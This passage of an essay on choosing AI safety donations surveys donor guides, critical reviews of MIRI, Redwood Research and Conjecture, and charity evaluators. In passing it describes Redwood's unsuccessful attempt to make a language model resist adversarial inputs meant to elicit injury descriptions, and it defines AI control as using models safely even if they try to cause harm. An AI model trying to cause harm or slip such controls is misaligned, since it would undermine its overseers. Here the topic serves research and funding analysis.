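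Mowshowitz sorts the groups by type of work rather than ranking them precisely, and gives each one two labels, one of which is his level of confidence. High confidence means that he knows enough to consider the group at least a good pick. Medium or low confidence means that the donor should do more checking herself, though he stresses that even low is high praise. In 2025 he was somewhat less confident about groups he had last examined in 2024, purely because his information was old. The confidence label therefore depends partly on how much he knows, and a donor who reads it as a grade will undervalue good groups that he didn't have time to examine well.

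His other label is for funding needs. Low means less than about $250,000 could fully fund the group, medium means up to about $2 million, and high means it could probably use more than that. These labels go out of date quickly. The AI Futures Project, which forecasts how AI will develop, went from medium in 2024 to no current need in 2025, thanks to private donations and a grant from the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

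Mowshowitz publishes hardly any negative reviews. He silently leaves out groups that he considers a poor use of extra money, groups that his honest opinion would hurt overall, and groups that ask to be removed. He also leaves out good groups that he knows too little about. A donor therefore can't learn much from a group's absence, even though a warning from someone who has read its application could save her a lot of money.

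He urges donors to use their own theory of impact, especially for policy work. If a donor thinks a group campaigns for bad laws, or campaigns badly, he says she shouldn't fund it, whatever his own view of the group. He also wants donors to use local knowledge. Large funders have probably already funded the best widely known projects, so those still seeking money tend to be ones that others have passed over, a problem called adverse selection. This is much less of a worry for a donor who knows a good researcher the large funders have never heard of, because she knows why nobody else has funded that researcher.

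Mowshowitz also warns against judging a charity only by what the next dollar would fund. Suppose Harbor Evals can afford either its core tests or extra computing time, but not both. If it pays for the tests and asks donors for the computing time, a donation looks unexciting. If it instead buys the computing time and announces that the tests will stop without new money, donating seems vital. Donors who consider only the next dollar will reward the second plan, and charities will learn to put their best work at risk. Mowshowitz therefore wants donors to reward past achievements and to stop making trusted groups prove their cost-effectiveness every year.

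Mowshowitz and Larks have quite different views of reserves. Larks wanted charities to depend on their donors, while Mowshowitz thinks constant fundraising distorts people's work and doesn't mind modest overfunding. His advice makes sense for donors who know and trust the people they fund. It is riskier for donors who have only seen a name on a list, since they may not notice if the work gets worse.

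### Dickens's case for advocacy

In *Where I Am Donating in 2025* (2025), Michael Dickens starts from the outcome he wants to make more likely, which is a global ban on superintelligent AI until someone has proved that it is safe. He considers policy and advocacy much more neglected than technical research. He doesn't expect the campaign for a pause to succeed, but calls it the least bad plan he has heard of, and admits that he has no strong argument for that judgment. His priorities had hardly changed since 2024, when his main donation went to PauseAI US, which organizes protests.

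In 2024 he was mostly guessing that protests work. In April 2025 he reviewed the strongest studies he could find and became fairly confident that peaceful protests help. But the good studies looked at nationwide protests, and he only suspects that small ones work too. He also came to think that PauseAI US's letter-writing campaigns to Congress might be the most important thing it does.

Mowshowitz's top pick for 2025 is Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong and a conference venue in Berkeley. He disclosed that he sits on the board of its former parent organization. Dickens doesn't discuss Lightcone among his top contenders and prefers MIRI, Palisade Research and PauseAI US. Among groups that can't receive tax-deductible gifts, his tentative favourite is ControlAI, which lobbies for a pause.

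Much of this difference comes from their goals. Mowshowitz wants to influence the policies of governments and AI companies, but he also values unconventional technical research, and he thinks Lightcone makes many other people's work more effective. A donor who mainly wants a ban has less reason to fund Lightcone's forum and venue.

They also trust different kinds of evidence. Mowshowitz had high confidence in the Effective Institutions Project, which tries to influence key decisions about AI, because of private information. He could reveal only part of it, including that the project had helped improve safety practices at a major AI company. Dickens is wary of political manoeuvres that he can't follow, and thinks a large minority of people in AI safety are predictably making things worse. He wants groups to put the risk from misaligned AI first, openly and loudly. He likes that the aims of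 PauseAI US's lobbyist are easy to understand, though the lobbyist has less experience than some others. Dickens's approach protects him from insiders who exaggerate, but he will probably miss some successes that aren't public.

Dickens is also more willing to compare causes by how much good an extra dollar would do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI could serve humans well and still be bad for animals. Work on that problem receives far less than 20% as much money as AI safety, so he argues that an extra dollar there may do more good. This assumes that the value of an extra dollar falls roughly in proportion to the money already spent. He still chose to give to groups that campaign for a pause in AI development, because they are also short of money and a pause would give people more time to work on both problems.

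One of Dickens's arguments for MIRI is weaker. He gives it a "stable preference bonus" because it was his second choice in 2015 and a finalist again in 2024, but MIRI now does very different work. Larks supported it in 2017 for its mathematics, while Dickens likes its popular book on AI risk, its conversations with policymakers and its research on how to carry out a ban. His preference for MIRI in 2015 is not much evidence about work that it started recently.

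### Surveys that don't rank

In 2023 Gavin Leech and co-authors published a long index of technical research agendas. A typical entry has a one-sentence summary, a theory of change, the names of some people involved, an estimate of full-time staff, recent outputs, criticisms, funders and a budget. They included every agenda they had heard of that at least one person had recently worked on, but left out governance and advocacy. *(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why* is a similar guide to what each group is trying to do, with rough staff numbers.

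Leech and his co-authors said they mainly wanted people to know who was doing what, because nobody can improve how a field divides its resources without knowing the current division. Larks's main aim, by contrast, was to direct donations. Leech and his co-authors referred donors to specialists such as Manifund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

The reviewers also knew too little to score the groups on trustworthiness. Most entries have a line for five qualities proposed by Eliezer Yudkowsky, including good security and a commitment to the common good, followed by a single question mark to remind readers how little people in the field know about each other. The funding figures can't be used to rank the groups either. Redwood Research's whole budget of $5.3 million appears under two agendas, so a donor can't work out what either one cost.

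### One reader and a much larger field

Larks shared drafts with four organizations in 2017 and at least 22 in 2021. By then he was spending more of his time collecting information and less analysing it, and he wanted to hire a research assistant. He covered only a sample of the papers from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, hadn't checked all the proofs, and admitted that he didn't fully understand some of the work.

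The field has grown a lot since then. A reviewer who spent one working day on each of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 grants would need about 18 weeks, and a day is not enough to read a productive lab's output for the year. Later reviewers have done less. Mowshowitz relies on a fund's applications to find most of his candidates, Dickens concentrates on policy and advocacy, and Leech and his co-authors said that nobody, including them, had read all the material in their index. One person probably could not review the whole field now as Larks did.

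Reviewers might disagree even if they had unlimited time. Alex Flint, in *Reflections on Larks' 2020 AI alignment literature review*, admired that year's review and thought Larks was right not to rely on simple counts, but he called the flywheel theory "completely wrong". He argued that more researchers produce more noise, and that most people find it hard to do deep work amid it. He wanted money to go to research with depth, although he had no quick way to recognise it. Even several years later, he found it very hard to say which papers from 2012 or 2018 had advanced the field. One commenter doubted that noise mattered so much, because a MIRI researcher had told her that he hardly read other people's work. Flint replied that he was happy to help anyone who wanted to contribute, but that he worried about drawing people in with prestige.

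Larks and Dickens disagree about whether public advocacy helps. In 2021, Larks thought that policy outreach to the general public was probably harmful because it could turn AI researchers against safety rules. In 2024, Dickens made his largest donation to a protest group. Timing may explain some of the difference, since AI is a much bigger public issue now than it was in 2021.

Reviewers who agree may have relied on the same source. Mowshowitz and Dickens both recommend Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. Palisade didn't answer Dickens's emails about its finances, so he relied on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's view that Palisade could use more money. Mowshowitz is one of that fund's judges. Larks shared Sempere's doubts about many of the researchers at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, but he had already read Sempere's review.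 A donor who finds the same group on two lists can check whether the second reviewer investigated it independently.

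## Critical reviews of single organizations

Mowshowitz leaves weak groups off his lists without comment, so his readers rarely learn what is wrong with them. In a critical review, by contrast, someone outside an organization argues publicly that it does less good than its funding implies. Three detailed examples are Holden Karnofsky's 2012 review of the Singularity Institute (now MIRI) and two anonymous reviews from 2023, one of Redwood Research and one of Conjecture.

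A critic can attack an organization's research, management, strategy or honesty, and each charge needs its own kind of evidence.

| Charge | What the critic has to show | Where the evidence usually is |
|---|---|---|
| Poor research | Specific flaws, or better work that others did with similar money | Published papers and code |
| Bad management | What happened to money or staff, and how often | Accounts; current and former staff |
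| Wrong strategy | A step from the work to lower risk that would fail even if the work were good | The organization's stated plans |
| Dishonesty | What someone said, to whom, and that they knew it was untrue | Documents; people who heard it |

Donors can often check criticisms of an organization's research or strategy themselves, but for criticisms of its management or honesty they usually depend on people who were there. They therefore need to know who those people are, or at least trust the critic who quotes them.

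### Karnofsky on the Singularity Institute

Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, thought that AI carried enormous risks but that the Singularity Institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. GiveWell (2010) published this view on its blog. Readers kept asking about it, so Karnofsky (2012) gave his reasons at length in *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)*.

The institute wanted to work out how to build a superhuman AI whose goals fit human values, which it called Friendly AI. Karnofsky thought this was dangerous even if the work went well. He put the chance of catastrophe from switching on such an AI above 90%, even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people had checked an apparently airtight argument that it was friendly. He reasoned that complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way.

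Karnofsky preferred what he called tool AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to the user. In his scheme, tools and agents both calculate which action would most increase some quantity, given the available data, but a tool displays and explains that action while an agent carries it out. If programmers can separate the calculation from the action, they can build only the tool, then use it to study how to make a safe agent. He complained that the institute had barely discussed this option. He also saw a more than 90% chance that its distinction between friendly and unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant or unimportant.

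His other complaints were about the organization. Someone had stolen $118,803 from it in 2009, about 22% of that year's budget. It published little per person, had few impressive endorsements, and had passed up chances to test itself on tasks with clear results. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support that. He used only information the institute had made public.

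Supporters often told Karnofsky that even a tiny chance of success would justify a donation, given the stakes. He rejected this argument and noted that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too. He advised donors who cared about such risks to put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better giving opportunity.

### The institute's replies

Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, conceded much of the review's criticism of its management. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, he described reforms that had started before the review came out. For example, the institute had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people now checked them regularly. He said he wanted to say that the institute had "tested every method except the method of trying", because when he became director and phoned its advisers, most told him that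 nobody there had ever asked them for advice.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder, wrote that he had known he couldn't run the institute, and that the people he hoped would run it hadn't succeeded. He argued that donations had kept it going long enough to hire Muehlhauser. This is a real objection to Karnofsky's advice to withhold money, since without donations the institute might have closed before it improved. But Muehlhauser pointed out that many of the reforms had cost very little, so earlier leaders could have made them.

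Donors who judge charities by the failures they disclose may end up favouring charities that hide theirs. This problem came up when commenters on *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* discussed the theft. The board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting it, but reported it anyway, partly because embezzlers often move from one nonprofit to the next until one of them reports the crime. Another participant knew of a charity that had lost more and told nobody. However, Karnofsky's complaint was partly that the institute had not properly explained the theft in public, which is a fair criticism.

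Yudkowsky replied that a tool AI could also cause disaster through the plans it recommended, so its designers would need much the same expertise. Muehlhauser added that even if six teams built only tools, a seventh could build an agent, because agents are more powerful. One commenter, a system administrator, said that once a program answered his questions reliably, he routinely let it act on its own so that he had less to do. AI companies have since begun selling agents that act for their users.

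### What Karnofsky changed his mind about

*Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About* (Karnofsky, 2016) summarises a longer document, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. The most important change was in how Karnofsky explained the lack of expert support for MIRI's arguments. In 2012 he had assumed that the relevant experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to give them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked on AI. Their colleagues seemed largely uninterested in the question, or afraid of appearing unserious, without necessarily having concrete reasons to dismiss it.

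Then Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, whose arguments Karnofsky considered very similar to MIRI's. Karnofsky had expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book, but it got a lot of positive attention, and he saw no AI researcher use anything like his tool argument against it. He concluded that no academic field had the relevant expertise, so a lack of expert endorsements was much weaker evidence than he had thought. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results, also convinced him that agents might be easier to build than tools.

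Karnofsky still saw some potential in tool AI and thought that many effective altruists undervalued practical feedback. He didn't think he had been illogical or dishonest with himself, since it had taken new evidence to change his mind. He also credited MIRI with fixing some of the problems he had criticised, particularly its lack of focus. By the time of Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), the institute was running research workshops, and Karnofsky was still asking its leaders who was doing what.

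His criticisms of the institute's management have held up better than his criticisms of its strategy. The institute accepted most of the management criticisms and acted on them. His criticisms of strategy relied partly on a wrong guess about what experts who had stayed silent believed. His change of mind about AI risk did not by itself mean that he endorsed MIRI's research, which had to be judged separately.

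### Omega on Redwood Research

In spring 2023 an anonymous account called Omega began *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a series about organizations with more than $10 million a year in funding. The first review covered Redwood Research, a nonprofit founded in 2021 that does technical research. A short summary, *[Linkpost] Critiques of Redwood Research*, lists the main criticisms: too few senior researchers in machine learning, too little contact with the wider machine learning community, underwhelming research given its funding, and a bad work culture.

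Redwood had received just over $21 million, mostly from Open Philanthropy. About a third of it paid for Constellation, an office that Redwood ran for itself and other groups. Omega compared Redwood with the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which received about $3 million a year, and wrote that Redwood had 3.5 times as much money but did not produce 3.5 times as much research. That figure seems to include the money for the office. Without the office money, Redwood had about $7 million a year, or 2.3 times as much as the Berkeley center. The comparison still supports Omega's criticism, but less strongly.

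Omega also compared what it considered Redwood's best paper with two good papers, one mainly by two independent researchers and the other by two PhD students. It admitted that it had picked these from the best academic and independent research. A single lab's work will usually look weak next to the best work from hundreds of other researchers, even if it is better than most of what they produce.

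The most detailed criticism was about a project in which Redwood tried to train a language model system never to describe someone getting injured, even when people searched hard for inputs that would make it fail. The system fell well short of that goal. Omega argued that this was predictable, because researchers had spent almost a decade trying to defend AI models against such inputs with little success. It thought a better look at the existing research could have saved a lot of time and money.

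Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, accepted that Redwood had made important mistakes in the project but denied that it had failed to understand the state of the field. Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor who had advised Redwood, argued that Omega's method would make almost any ambitious research look bad early on. People had told him at the start that some of his own most successful projects would fail. He thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but should have dropped its approach after one or two months instead of several. He attributed some of the delay to Redwood not knowing the literature, which partly supports Omega's criticism.

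Early failures are weak evidence that a lab is poor. Suppose a good lab's ambitious projects succeed 10% of the time and a poor lab's succeed 2% of the time. After three projects, the good lab has no successes in 73% of cases (0.9³) and the poor lab in 94% (0.98³). Three failures should therefore cut a donor's odds that the lab is good by less than a quarter. The donor may learn more from how the lab ran its projects, such as how soon it noticed that something wasn't working.

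The criticisms of Redwood's work culture came mostly from private conversations. Omega reported that Redwood had fired people after personal problems made them temporarily less productive, and that trial periods had lasted up to four months. Omega knew of at least four people who had left Redwood, thought about leaving or turned down work there because of the culture or the lack of diversity. Redwood told Omega privately that it disputed the claim that its leaders didn't prioritize these matters. One commenter, who had also spoken to current and former staff, thought Omega had pointed out real problems but had made it hard to see what anyone should do about them.

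Omega corrected the review several times in its first few days. The review had claimed that Redwood received more money from Open Philanthropy than any other nonprofit lab, but a reader pointed out that OpenAI had received $30 million while it was a nonprofit. Omega removed a complaint about unwelcome flirting after learning that the incident hadn't happened at Constellation. Some contributors also raised their opinion of Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief technology officer, as a researcher after Steinhardt vouched for him.

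### Omega on Conjecture

Conjecture, a for-profit company in London, had raised about $10 million, mostly from investors. In the second review, *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, Omega wrote that all of Conjecture's public research combined would not meet the standard of a workshop paper, a lower bar than a full conference paper. Omega complained of unclear assumptions, cherry-picked evidence and claims that went far beyond the evidence. Conjecture had already admitted some mistakes in a public account of its first year, but it disagreed with Omega about others. Conjecture thought it had put too much work into making its posts clear and polished, while Omega found many of them hard to understand.

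Omega's more serious charge was that Conjecture and its chief executive, Connor Leahy, had misrepresented themselves to several outside parties. An experienced researcher recalled Leahy saying that he would tell investors the company was very interested in products, although it focused mainly on safety. Omega also said Conjecture had overstated to governments how respected it was in AI safety, and Omega had heard that the company was losing goodwill among policymakers. Omega gave no further details because its sources had asked for confidentiality, and it acknowledged that this made it hard for Conjecture to respond.

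Some readers questioned these claims. One asked whether Omega had spoken to the investors, who might have known that Conjecture cared mostly about safety. Another couldn't judge the claim about policymakers because the writers, the sources and the policymakers were all anonymous. A third argued that advising a government depends more on broad knowledge of AI and its risks than on a strong publication record, and thought Leahy did decently by that standard.

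Omega agreed with some of the criticism and said it should have made clearer that its doubts came partly from the staff's limited research record. It also revised its advice against working at Conjecture, and could now imagine the company being the best choice for a small fraction of people, such as those who liked its new research plan and could work without much mentoring.

### Anonymity and the right of reply

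Omega's contributors said they would have liked to sign their names but thought it would be professionally unwise. Open Philanthropy, Redwood's main funder, also funded much of the rest of the field, so a researcher who criticises one of its large grants may later need a grant or a job from someone who approved it. If every critic had to sign, donors would probably hear mainly from people with secure jobs or income from elsewhere.

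*Against Anonymous Hit Pieces*, a reply to the series, called on Omega to disclose its authors' funding, affiliations and conflicts of interest. It also appealed to the right to face one's accuser and warned that anonymous attacks are easy to abuse. A rival for the same grants could write one, for example. Omega told readers not to assume that its authors were unbiased or had nothing to gain. It said that one senior and one junior technical researcher wrote the Redwood review. For the Conjecture review, it mentioned one experienced technical researcher and one non-technical member of the effective altruism community. These descriptions give readers some idea of the authors' expertise but don't show who pays them.

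Readers can check whether Conjecture's posts support a review's claims without knowing who wrote the review. Anonymity is a much bigger problem when the evidence is a private conversation, because readers then have to trust an unknown author's account of an unknown source. A respected person could partly solve this by learning the critics' identities, checking their ties and sources, and vouching for them publicly. If the critics instead disclosed all their employers and grants, readers might be able to identify them because the field is so small.

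Both critics gave the organizations a chance to respond before publication. Karnofsky showed Muehlhauser a draft, printed Muehlhauser's comment at the top of the review, and counted his frankness in the institute's favour. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and the institute sent him 13,940. Omega showed drafts to Redwood and Conjecture and published Conjecture's response with the review.

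Letting an organization respond to a draft review catches some errors, but not all. Redwood saw a draft, yet the mistake about OpenAI's grant survived, perhaps because it concerned another organization. Omega said that the Redwood review had taken at least 50 hours, that outside readers of the final version would have caught some of its mistakes, and that it planned to use such readers in future. Advance access doesn't guarantee a full response either. One reader was surprised that Thomas, who had received the review before publication, did not respond to the charges about senior staff, contact with other researchers or conflicts of interest.

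In a comment on *Omega's Shortform*, one reader strongly disagreed with both of Omega's reviews but still wanted people to scrutinise organizations in the field. He thought the evidence about Leahy's character was the most important part of the Conjecture review, though it was also among the hardest parts for outsiders to check.

### Whether the reviews changed any funding

No funder appears to have said publicly that one of these reviews made it cancel or reduce a grant. Karnofsky's review explained why GiveWell had already decided not to recommend the institute. Open Philanthropy later funded MIRI, but only after Karnofsky had changed his mind about AI risk. Omega advised against further funding for Conjecture until the company dealt with the main concerns, but donors had little leverage because Conjecture relied mostly on investors.

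It is also hard to tell whether the reviews improved the organizations. Muehlhauser had begun his reforms before Karnofsky published his review. Omega reported that Redwood's leaders already knew about the complaints over firings and were introducing norms such as giving two months' notice or feedback before firing someone. Redwood later focused mainly on AI control, which means finding ways to use AI models safely even if they try to cause harm. But it had changed direction several times before Omega's review, so this later change is little evidence that the review had any effect.

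## Relying on charity evaluators and donor advisers

Omega spent at least 50 hours reviewing Redwood, more time than most donors have for one organization. Most donors instead defer to an evaluator, giving where it recommends because checking the evaluator takes less time than checking the charities. A fund may support twenty organizations in a year, so a donor who examines its methods once can avoid investigating each organization separately.

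Deferring to an evaluator makes sense if it knows more than the donor, has roughly the same goals, and lets someone check its work. An evaluator can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, a well-informed adviser who cares mostly about nuclear war is a poor guide for a donor who cares only about AI.

### How Longview and Founders Pledge choose grants

Longview starts with a longlist of projects from its own researchers and its network of experts. According to Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking*, staff then investigate the most promising ones in two stages. They first ask what the grant's biggest effects would be, what would happen without it, how competent the key people are, and how it might fail or do harm. Later they resolve the open questions, settle the budget and write down predictions. Longview recommends the grant if at least two team members consider it exceptional.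 It gives the donors it advises a written report that includes the best case against the grant.

Donors who give more see more of this. Anyone could give to Longview Philanthropy's Emerging Challenges Fund, which opened in 2022 and stopped taking donations in September 2026. People with more than $100,000 to give can get recommendations on AI grants or join Longview's private funds, and those who give more than $1 million a year can get its full advising service. According to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*, the private fund of that name raised $20 million in its first nine months, to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organizations. Longview shares the report on those grants only with people considering giving more than $100,000. It says that keeping such reports private lets it fund riskier or confidential projects.

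The public fund was much smaller. In 2025 it took in $1.5 million from 2,171 donors and made six grants, while Longview Philanthropy as a whole supported more than 50 projects. The grantees included groups that help governments hire people who understand AI, groups that arrange talks between the US and China, and groups that test whether AI models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Founders Pledge explains its grants by the gaps it sees in the field. In the first half of 2026, it saw two gaps: regulators couldn't yet test AI models well enough, and the institutions that would use the tests might lose political support or duplicate each other's work. To improve testing, it directed $200,000 to Apart Research and $63,000 to the EvalEval Coalition, in addition to the FAR.AI grant. Another $301,600 went to Future Matters, which coordinates about 130 organizations, and $100,000 went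 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank. Members of the Founders Pledge community, rather than its fund, supplied $200,000 of the total. Founders Pledge gave reasons for each grant but, unlike Longview in its private reports, did not give the case against any of them.

Founders Pledge reported $10.8 million in contributions to its work on catastrophic risks for 2025, and 15 grantees. A donor can't tell from that total how much reached AI safety organizations that year, because it covers all catastrophic risks and includes both gifts that members made directly and contributions to a separate fund that invests money to give away later. Anyone can give to Founders Pledge's Global Catastrophic Risks Fund through the website of Giving What We Can, a charity that promotes effective giving.

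### What Giving What We Can found in 2023

Giving What We Can evaluates charity evaluators rather than individual charities, and recommends the funds and charities chosen by the evaluators it trusts. In November 2023 it published its findings on the Emerging Challenges Fund, which it had helped to launch, and on EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund.

Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, estimated that about ten researcher-days were available per evaluator, or two people for one working week. Planning and discussion took up much of that time. He had nearly complete files for several of the Emerging Challenges Fund's grants, but for the rest he saw only what Longview had told donors, which left out some considerations. He also saw some or all of the reasoning behind six other Longview grants or investigations, along with Longview's internal process documents and list of advisers.

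Townsend was impressed by how many experts Longview could call on and how well it weighed their views. For one technical grant, Longview had consulted two highly qualified outside advisers and made later payments depend on the first year's results. Townsend looked for gaps in the reasoning and found no significant ones, which is good evidence that Longview reasons carefully. It is weaker evidence that Longview's conclusions are right, because he didn't know the technical area and had to take most of the key premises on trust from Longview and its advisers.

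Townsend could test an older grant more directly because he already knew the grantee. Longview had made forecasts about it but hadn't fully checked them. He compared them with public information and found that the grantee had done as well as Longview expected or better. This result is encouraging, but it comes from only one grant.

Some files contained much less reasoning than others, although these were mostly for smaller grants. At least one file had very little on how large the grant should be. Forecasts were optional, and Longview checked them only when it renewed a grant. Townsend also saw only one project that Longview had considered thoroughly but not funded. That is a serious gap, because a donor who defers to a fund relies just as much on its judgment about which projects to turn down as on its judgment about which to fund.

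In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, Giving What We Can concluded that the Long-Term Future Fund had strong applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and plenty of room for more money. But it also concluded that the fund recorded too little of its reasoning and was slow to answer applicants, mainly because applications had grown faster than the fund's capacity to assess them.

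Townsend thought Longview's processes needed less improvement than the Long-Term Future Fund's, but didn't conclude that its grants were better. The Long-Term Future Fund backed individuals and small new projects that might otherwise have received nothing. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund mostly backed larger organizations, and its grants were more likely to displace money from Open Philanthropy or from the rich donors Longview advises. To compare the two funds, Giving What We Can would have needed to know the value of an extra dollar to a young researcher, to an established think tank, and to whatever the displaced money went to instead. It had no good way to estimate any of these.

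So Giving What We Can recommended both funds and decided to split its own Risks and Resilience Fund evenly between them. An even split is reasonable when a donor has no evidence either way and both funds can use the money, since it limits the damage if one of them is bad. It doesn't mean that the two are equally good. Giving What We Can's *Risks and Resilience Fund* lists payments from October 2024 to July 2026 totaling $619,455.74, £174,895.16 and €61,088.03 to each fund.

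Giving What We Can's top rating meant only that it knew of no clearly better option, and in this field it had looked at only two funds. It had at first described its standard as whether an evaluator reliably finds the most cost-effective opportunities, but outside reviewers objected that, taken literally, no evaluator could claim this.

### When the donor's aims differ

The Emerging Challenges Fund covered AI, engineered pathogens and nuclear weapons, so donors who cared only about AI also paid for other work. It preferred projects whose rationale many donors could understand, which made it a poor choice for anyone who thought the best AI safety research was hard to explain.

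Funging makes it more important for donors to share major funders' aims. Giving What We Can's *Emerging Challenges Fund* warned that major funders would often respond to the fund's grants by giving less to the same organizations. Giving What We Can considered this a good thing, but suggested that donors check whether they shared those funders' values by looking through Open Philanthropy's past grants.

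Donors can also trust an adviser on one subject but not another. One commenter on Longview's 2025 summary endorsed its Frontier AI Fund but not its Digital Sentience Fund, which supports work on whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally. The commenter expected that fund to draw people toward questions about the welfare of near-future AI rather than about the far larger number of digital minds that might exist later. The fund's manager replied that he also cared most about making the long-term future go well, but thought broad research and field-building were among the best ways to do it. The two disagreed about the grants despite largely sharing an aim, so it can help donors to ask an adviser about methods as well as values.

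### How long a rating lasts

Giving What We Can (GWWC) didn't evaluate another AI safety funder in the next two years. *GWWC's 2024 evaluations of evaluators* covered Founders Pledge's global health fund and two programmes at Animal Charity Evaluators. GWWC decided not to recommend the Founders Pledge fund, so it does turn down well-known evaluators. In 2025 it looked at GiveWell and the Happier Lives Institute, which studies how charities affect people's wellbeing. *GWWC's 2025 evaluations of evaluators* listed the two catastrophic-risk funds among the organization's next priorities.

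Both funds announced their closure before it could re-evaluate them. By then, donors had been relying on the November 2023 ratings for more than two and a half years.

In August 2026, EA Funds replaced the Long-Term Future Fund with the Transformative AI Fund, and Giving What We Can declined to transfer the old fund's rating to the new one. Giving What We Can's *Transformative AI Fund* explains that the new fund has different managers, who work on it full-time, and a remit limited to advanced AI. The new fund also had no grantmaking record to examine. Giving What We Can saw it as a good sign that the old fund's managers had handed over about $1 million that they could have distributed as grants.

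This was the right decision, because the 2023 evaluation had assessed a particular team and its process. The old criticisms may not apply either. Replies were slow because the team couldn't keep up with applications, and full-time managers may not have that problem.

Giving What We Can wanted to complete several new evaluations in 2026. It approached eight potential evaluators, but only Longview's Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund was ready. That left it with no evaluated fund for AI safety once the old ones had made their final grants. Giving What We Can's *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026) says that it will probably hold at least some of the money it receives from October 2026 until it finishes more evaluations in early 2027. If no evaluator passes, it expects its own researchers to choose grants with advice from experts. Donors who think AI safety money is much more useful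 now than in a year have a good reason not to wait.

### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

In the 2025 forum thread where he defended rough estimates, Dickens also said that AI safety has no equivalent of GiveWell. A Longview employee replied that Longview advises donors with more than $100,000 and uses cost-effectiveness estimates, though its method differs from GiveWell's. But this service doesn't help someone with $5,000 or give the public a set of estimates to check.

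Part of the reason is that results are hard to measure. Giving What We Can noted that GiveWell also relies on subjective judgement, for instance when it compares saving a life with improving one. But GiveWell's estimates can draw on studies of people who received vitamin supplements or malaria nets. In AI safety, Townsend found that there were no widely agreed measures of success and that experts often disagreed about whether a grant would do good or harm. This kind of disagreement can lead one evaluator to fund a project that another would pay to stop, whereas evaluators who disagree only about the size of a benefit may still rank charities in a similar order.

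Lydia Nottingham's 20-hour trial ran into a simpler problem, a lack of public information, and left six organizations unranked. Of the 13 nonprofits she started with, these six were the ones publicly asking for donations: the Center for AI Safety, Simplex, Orthogonal, Coordinal Research, Luthien and the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. She found two of them only because they had posted on Manifund.

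She wanted to know why Open Philanthropy had funded Timaeus but not the others on her list, and couldn't tell whether the others had applied. She could find only three featured AI grants from Longview. She had hoped Manifund might play GiveWell's role, but concluded that it didn't have the resources to evaluate every organization by hand. Her 20 hours were only about a quarter of the time Giving What We Can spent on a single evaluator, so her result doesn't show that a paid team would fail.

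It isn't clear who would pay for such a team, though. The 2,171 people who gave to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund in 2025 contributed an average of about $700 each, together no more than 3% of the money Longview directed that year. Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* says Longview closed the fund because running it well takes sustained attention and Longview's comparative advantage is advising major donors. This makes sense for Longview, which can move far more money by spending an hour with one rich donor than by writing for thousands of small donors. But if every evaluator reasons this way, the best research will stay private.

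### When a refusal counts against a project

A donor with no evaluator to follow may look for a promising project herself. She then has to allow for adverse selection, because better-informed funders may already have refused the project she finds.

Suppose 100 projects apply to a large fund and 40 of them are worth supporting. The fund supports 80% of the good projects and 20% of the weak ones, which comes to 32 good projects and 12 weak ones. Of the 56 it refuses, only 8 are good. A donor considering one of those 56 should therefore give it a 14% chance of being good, down from 40% before she learned of the refusal. By Bayes' rule, the refusal divides the odds that the project is good by four, from 2:3 to 1:6, because the fund is a quarter as likely to refuse a good project as a weak one (20% against 80%).

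If the fund instead has time to assess only 30 of the 100, chosen at random, and rejects the rest unread, it supports about 10 good projects and 4 weak ones. Roughly 35% of the projects it rejects are good, so a donor learns very little from a rejection.

| What the donor knows | Chance that the project is good |
|---|---|
| Nothing about other funders | 40% |
| One fund assessed and refused it | 14% |
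| Two equally skilled funds refused it independently | 4% |
| One fund refused it, and a second copied the first | 14% |
| One fund refused it, but that fund reads only 30% of applications | 35% |

Refusals by large funders in this field are probably not fully independent. Townsend saw signs that Longview and another funder had shared their internal reasoning. Longview also gets money from Open Philanthropy, the biggest funder in the field. Open Philanthropy's *Longview Philanthropy general support (October 2024)* (2024) describes a $15.2 million grant towards Longview's operating costs. The two may well disagree about many projects, but a donor who hears that both rejected a project shouldn't assume that each investigated it separately unless she knows they did.

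A grantmaker's refusal may be weak evidence against a project, often because the grantmaker lacks the capacity to evaluate it properly. A project that has waited months for an answer hasn't been judged yet. The Long-Term Future Fund struggled with its volume of applications in 2023, and Coefficient Giving is short of staff time.

Funders also refuse good projects that are outside their scope, and a donor can learn almost nothing about a project's quality from these refusals. The Transformative AI Fund rarely gives more than $300,000, so it would probably turn down an established lab that asked for $2 million, however good the lab was. The Emerging Challenges Fund had reason to pass over good research that was hard to explain to the public.

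A funder's name may also cause political problems for the group it supports. In 2024 the Emerging Challenges Fund gave over half its money to civil society groups that had been invited to help draft the European Union's code of practice for AI. Longview argued that these groups needed a variety of donors to stay credibly independent of any single interest. A group that lobbies for laws on AI companies might be better off without money from Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. If a large funder does not fund a group for that reason, small donors may be especially useful.

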